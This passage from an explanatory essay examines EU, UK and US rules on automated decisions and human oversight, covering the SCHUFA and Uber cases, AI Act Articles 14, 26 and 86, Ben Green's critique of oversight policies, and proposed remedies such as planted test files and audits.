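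The meaning of "draws strongly" is open to dispute. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants with a score below 50 and 4% of those above it, while another refuses 55% and 40%. The first bank seems to rely on the score far more, but people with low scores may also have low incomes, and the bank might have refused them for that reason alone. A better test would examine applicants whose score conflicts with the rest of their file, such as someone with a poor score, a high salary and no debts. If the bank nearly always refuses these people, the score in effect determines the decision.

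The ruling did not outlaw credit scores, because the exceptions still apply. It left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations.

### An explanation that people can use

In a later case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her creditworthiness as insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that her credit score was good, so the refusal made little sense to her.

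In February 2025 the court ruled that CK was entitled to learn how the decision about her was made. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". A general account of the software would not achieve this, and neither would a page of formulas, which the court's adviser in the SCHUFA case had already considered useless to most people without an explanation.

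The driver in Lyon could not prepare a reply if told only that "our systems detected irregular trips". It would be more useful to tell him, for example, that he had exceeded the expected distance by more than 40% on three trips between 8 and 10 p.m. on 3 May, and that this had triggered the suspension. He could then mention the bridge. A dishonest driver might use the same information to keep his detours below 40%, so companies have some reason for secrecy. The court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see, as Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access and protecting trade* explains. This prevents the company from being the only judge of its own claim, but adds another stage to the dispute.

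### Years without a remedy

The software could stop a driver's income immediately, but the legal response took years. The four drivers waited two and a half years for their appeal ruling. The fine for the suspensions came about six years after the French complaint, when some of the events were already eight years old. Uber is still contesting the 2023 and 2024 fines as well. Close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines has been annulled or faces a legal challenge, according to a May 2026 analysis that PPC Land cites.

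Even if the latest fine is upheld, it will not replace the drivers' lost earnings. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, founder of PersonalData.IO, told Reuters that the group was preparing a class action to seek compensation. Each driver may have to show what a suspension cost them, using trip and income records from as far back as 2018.

Another claim, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, challenges the software that sets drivers' pay for each trip and chooses which drivers are offered it. A person could review a suspension before it takes effect, but could hardly review every trip offer while the passenger waits. If the court finds that these are solely automated decisions with significant effects, Uber will have to rely on one of Article 22's exceptions or distribute work differently. The outcome may also depend on the European Commission's proposal to rewrite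 the article.

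## Laws that require human oversight

A company can take its decisions outside Article 22 by giving reviewers enough time and authority. The EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which people take a full part. Developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must make human oversight possible, and organisations that use these systems must provide the overseers. These duties protect people only if the overseers notice the software's mistakes, which many participants in the experiments on automation bias failed to do.

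### Duties under the AI Act

The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and some police work. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the duties of the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
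- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or choose not to use it at all
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar.

Suppose the cleaner's agency buys a fraud-scoring system designed to meet these rules. The caseworker's screen might show a warning about over-reliance, an explanation of the score of 74 and a button that cancels the flag. If she confirms the flag without opening the payslips, the provider may still have complied, because it only had to enable her to remain aware of automation bias. In Skitka's experiment, awareness reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

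*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can't control how many files an agency gives each caseworker.

As the system's "deployer", the agency has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the system, tell people it is using the system on them, and make sure any input data it controls are sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the regulator. The article sets no minimum time for reviewing a case, so a regulator would have to argue that one minute per flag is not enough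 "support".

Face recognition has stricter rules. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this disproportionate. Detroit police required three approvals and still wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff. Article 26 also forbids police from making a decision that harms someone legally based solely on a face search of recorded images. Police arrested Robert Williams after a line-up as well as a face match, so a force in a similar case could argue that it had not relied "solely" on the software.

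The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that are only partly automated, so it could help someone like the fourth Uber driver, who got no explanation because the company had interviewed him. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. For the cleaner, "a discrepancy in your income" might count as a main element, but it would not tell her which figure to contest.

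Some of the worst automated decision systems would probably fall outside the Act altogether, because it defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. Robodebt, for example, applied a formula that officials had written out in full.

### Postponed dates and an unfinished amendment

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. A month earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

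Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their existing systems comply. A private company's existing system is exempt unless its design changes significantly after the duties take effect, so a bank that installs a loan-scoring system in November 2027 could use it for years without meeting them.

The starting date for the right to an explanation is less clear. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial website that reproduces the Act, gives 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right before then.

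The 2026 regulation also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations now only have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge, though they must still appoint trained overseers for high-risk systems. The regulation also lets organisations that use AI, and not only those that develop high-risk systems, process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This would give a city in Amsterdam's position a clearer legal basis for checking whom its model wrongly flags.

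Article 22 of the GDPR had not changed by late October 2026. The European Commission had proposed a new version, which EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, criticised for no longer framing the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March, EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft by the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop that change. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, but White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it still had to negotiate with the other EU institutions.

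### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make most solely automated decisions without relying on one of the three narrow exceptions. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if asked. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

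A lender that may lawfully automate a refusal has less incentive to employ someone just to click "approve" all day. But the safeguards help only people who know about them and have time to use them, and the help usually comes after the decision has harmed them. The safeguards also stop applying if a human is meaningfully involved, so a refused borrower may have fewer rights after a poor human review than after none.

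California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more precisely. A reviewer counts only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business that uses automated technology without such a reviewer for important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, must notify people in advance. It must also generally let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply.

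Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, depended less on whether a human reviewer was involved. It covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, so a company could not avoid the law just by having a person sign off. After refusing someone, the company would have had to give its main reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The bookkeeper whose CV the software misread could have used all three rights. The state postponed the law in 2025, before these duties took effect, so the 2024 version produced no results to judge it by.

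### Ben Green's objection

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requirements like these can do more harm than good. He examined 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement. In his view, people can't do what any of these policies require of them, so the policies make faulty systems look safe and the operator takes the blame when something goes wrong.

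Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid by adding a nominal reviewer, and many of the most disputed government systems already leave the final decision to a person. Giving that person discretion doesn't solve the problem, because people are poor at judging when the software is wrong. Green cites research in which people rejected accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones. Policies that require meaningful human involvement don't define it precisely, and Green doubts that the aids they suggest would help. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and greater transparency about a model made them worse at correcting its errors. If those results hold in practice, the interpretation tools mentioned in Article 14 could make oversight worse.

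Green draws on an older puzzle about automation. An agency often buys software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find the software's mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Green finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court said a score could inform a sentence but not determine it, and upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so judges have no reason to use one that can't change any.

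Green's main example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit. After Williams's arrest, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said face recognition had not failed. The three companies behind the system also blamed its operators. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and a detective had no say in whether the department bought it. Green also describes how Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it merely a "second opinion".

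The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. It describes most of the bail judges much better than it describes the staff of the Allegheny County hotline, whom Green mentions only briefly, as an exception. The cleaner's caseworker only has to compare a payslip with a tax record, not predict fraud better than the software does.

Green supports his claim about legitimacy with examples, not by comparing governments that require human oversight with governments that don't. Australia and Michigan adopted disastrous systems without promising that an official would review each case, so governments don't need that promise to make bad choices. But organisations do use human oversight as a defence once they have it. UnitedHealth and Workday both defend their software by saying that other people make the decisions.

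### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, led by Alexia Gaudeul, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. They recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some used an ordinary system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair.

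The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair system, although their own prejudices still had some influence. In later interviews, they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

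These results support Green on discrimination, and the participants make such decisions for a living. But as in other experiments, no real applicant lost a job or a loan. The study also doesn't show that overseers would miss a plain factual error, such as two months' wages recorded in a single month.

Discrimination is especially hard to catch case by case. Suppose software recommends 40% of qualified men and 30% of equally qualified women. A recruiter who sees 20 of each would expect it to recommend eight men and six women, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Detecting the gap reliably would take about 350 applicants of each sex. A conscientious recruiter might work for years without noticing a gap that an analyst with all the company's records could find in an afternoon. Enforcing laws against biased software therefore requires someone to examine the totals, however good the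 individual reviewers are.

### What overseers need

The EDPS also warns against relying too readily on human oversight, but it thinks oversight can work if organisations design it carefully. It calls oversight "effective" only when it tangibly improves outcomes, and lists several mistaken assumptions that hinder effective oversight.

Human oversight depends partly on overseers having the power to act. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm, and better training would not have given it that power.

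Another is that the software will hand difficult cases to a person. It will do so only if its developers build in a way to recognise them. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that should alert an official when income records conflict with what a claimant has declared. The cleaner's case involved such a conflict. A simple rule that sent every conflict of this kind to a caseworker before scoring could have prevented the flag, and the caseworker would have known what to check.

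Combining a person with a machine can also produce the weaknesses of both. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automated system that sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had little information about the system and inadequate training, and they struggled to override it in an emergency. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. An override is of little use to people who don't know when or how to use it.

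Some evidence suggests that a better procedure helps. Green cites studies in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to give a preliminary answer before seeing its suggestion. This doesn't remove the bias, since Rosbach's pathologists gave their own estimates first and still abandoned some correct ones. Time and professional knowledge also seem to matter, judging by the physicians in the Texas Medicare pilot and Michigan's fraud investigators. Neither case was a controlled trial, but both suggest that human reviewers can sometimes make a difference.

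### Proof before a system goes live

Green does not want governments to remove human reviewers or give up algorithms entirely. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all. Some uses would be forbidden outright, and he includes police face recognition among them. For the rest, the proper role of the software would depend on how far it can be trusted and how much the decision calls for individual judgement:

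| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy software | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| Trustworthy software | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it would then have to show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on members of the public to find the obvious problems, then testing the system with the officials who will use it. After launch, the agency would monitor overrides, including any racial differences in them.

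A test of this kind can be small. An agency needs about 250 wrong recommendations to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share of errors that reviewers catch if the true share is near 80%. The radiology and hiring experiments show that researchers can run such tests with professionals. Amsterdam's pilot shows that a trial can stop a bad system before a full launch, although it tested the model more than the people reviewing its flags. Nobody has shown that making these tests compulsory reduces wrong decisions, and Green found no policy that required them when he wrote. Reviewers may also be more careful during a test than after years of reviewing flags.

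### Planted cases in everyday work

An agency can keep testing after launch by mixing invented files into the reviewers' normal work. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. This method would produce the kind of evidence that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found missing in the Uber case.

Suppose the cleaner's agency plants 100 false flags among the year's 5,850 and its caseworkers catch 60 of them. If the system's real errors are equally hard to spot, the caseworkers are confirming about 40% of its 4,950 false flags, which affects about 1,980 honest claims. Allowing for chance, the figure is probably between 1,500 and 2,500. At 30 minutes a file, the test adds 50 hours to a workload of 2,925 hours.

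The agency would also have to plant some files that look like real fraud, because a caseworker who cancelled every flag would catch all 100 errors. The invented files must be realistic. If they contain obvious mistakes, staff may catch 90% of them and the agency will wrongly conclude that only 495 honest people are losing money. If managers use the results to punish individuals, staff will concentrate on recognising the fakes.

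Regularly planting errors for reviewers to find may not cure automation bias, but an agency that knows its reviewers miss 40% of errors can at least give them more time or stop using the software.

### Public approval

Green's second safeguard would bar an agency from using a system until the public or an elected body had approved the agency's written case for it. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must get the council's approval for surveillance technology after publishing a report and discussing it at an open meeting. American federal agencies follow a comparable procedure for new regulations, publishing a proposal and responding to comments.

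This would make the people who choose a system responsible for it and give outsiders a chance to find faults early. A welfare lawyer reading an honest description of Robodebt would probably have asked about casual workers. But Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a proposal that did not mention averaging, so approval is a weak safeguard without accurate information. Voters may also support a harsh system because few of them expect to claim benefits. Green regards strong public participation as an unsolved problem, and he offers no evidence that the Cambridge procedure has prevented harmful decisions.

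### Appeals and correction for everyone

An independent appeal can correct mistakes that internal reviewers have a reason to ignore. Dolores Millam lost twice before a judge ordered her insurer to pay. But few people appeal, and Green objects that a right to human review after a decision puts the burden on the person the decision has already harmed.

Appeal bodies could examine a random sample of uncontested decisions, much as the US inspector general examined a sample of Medicare Advantage denials. If about 13% of refusals were wrong, a sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the error rate to within roughly three percentage points.

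Once someone finds a fault that affects many cases, the agency can correct all of them without waiting for each person to ask. This remedy has the best record of reaching people. Michigan's review reversed nearly nine times as many fraud findings as appeals had resolved, and Australia promised refunds whether or not people had appealed. Both corrections came years late and only after outside pressure.

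Correction on this scale can also be too generous, as NRC alleged of the Dutch compensation scheme. An agency can reduce this risk by reversing only the step that was wrong. For example, Michigan could cancel a fraud finding based on averaged wages and still ask the employer for weekly figures.

To do any of this, an agency must be able to list the people its error affected. Article 26 requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Michigan completed its review two years after the last automated finding, by which time an agency that had kept its logs for only six months might have been unable to tell which people it had wrongly accused. The article also requires organisations to suspend a system they have reason to think is dangerous, but it doesn't require them to reopen decisions they have already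 made with it.
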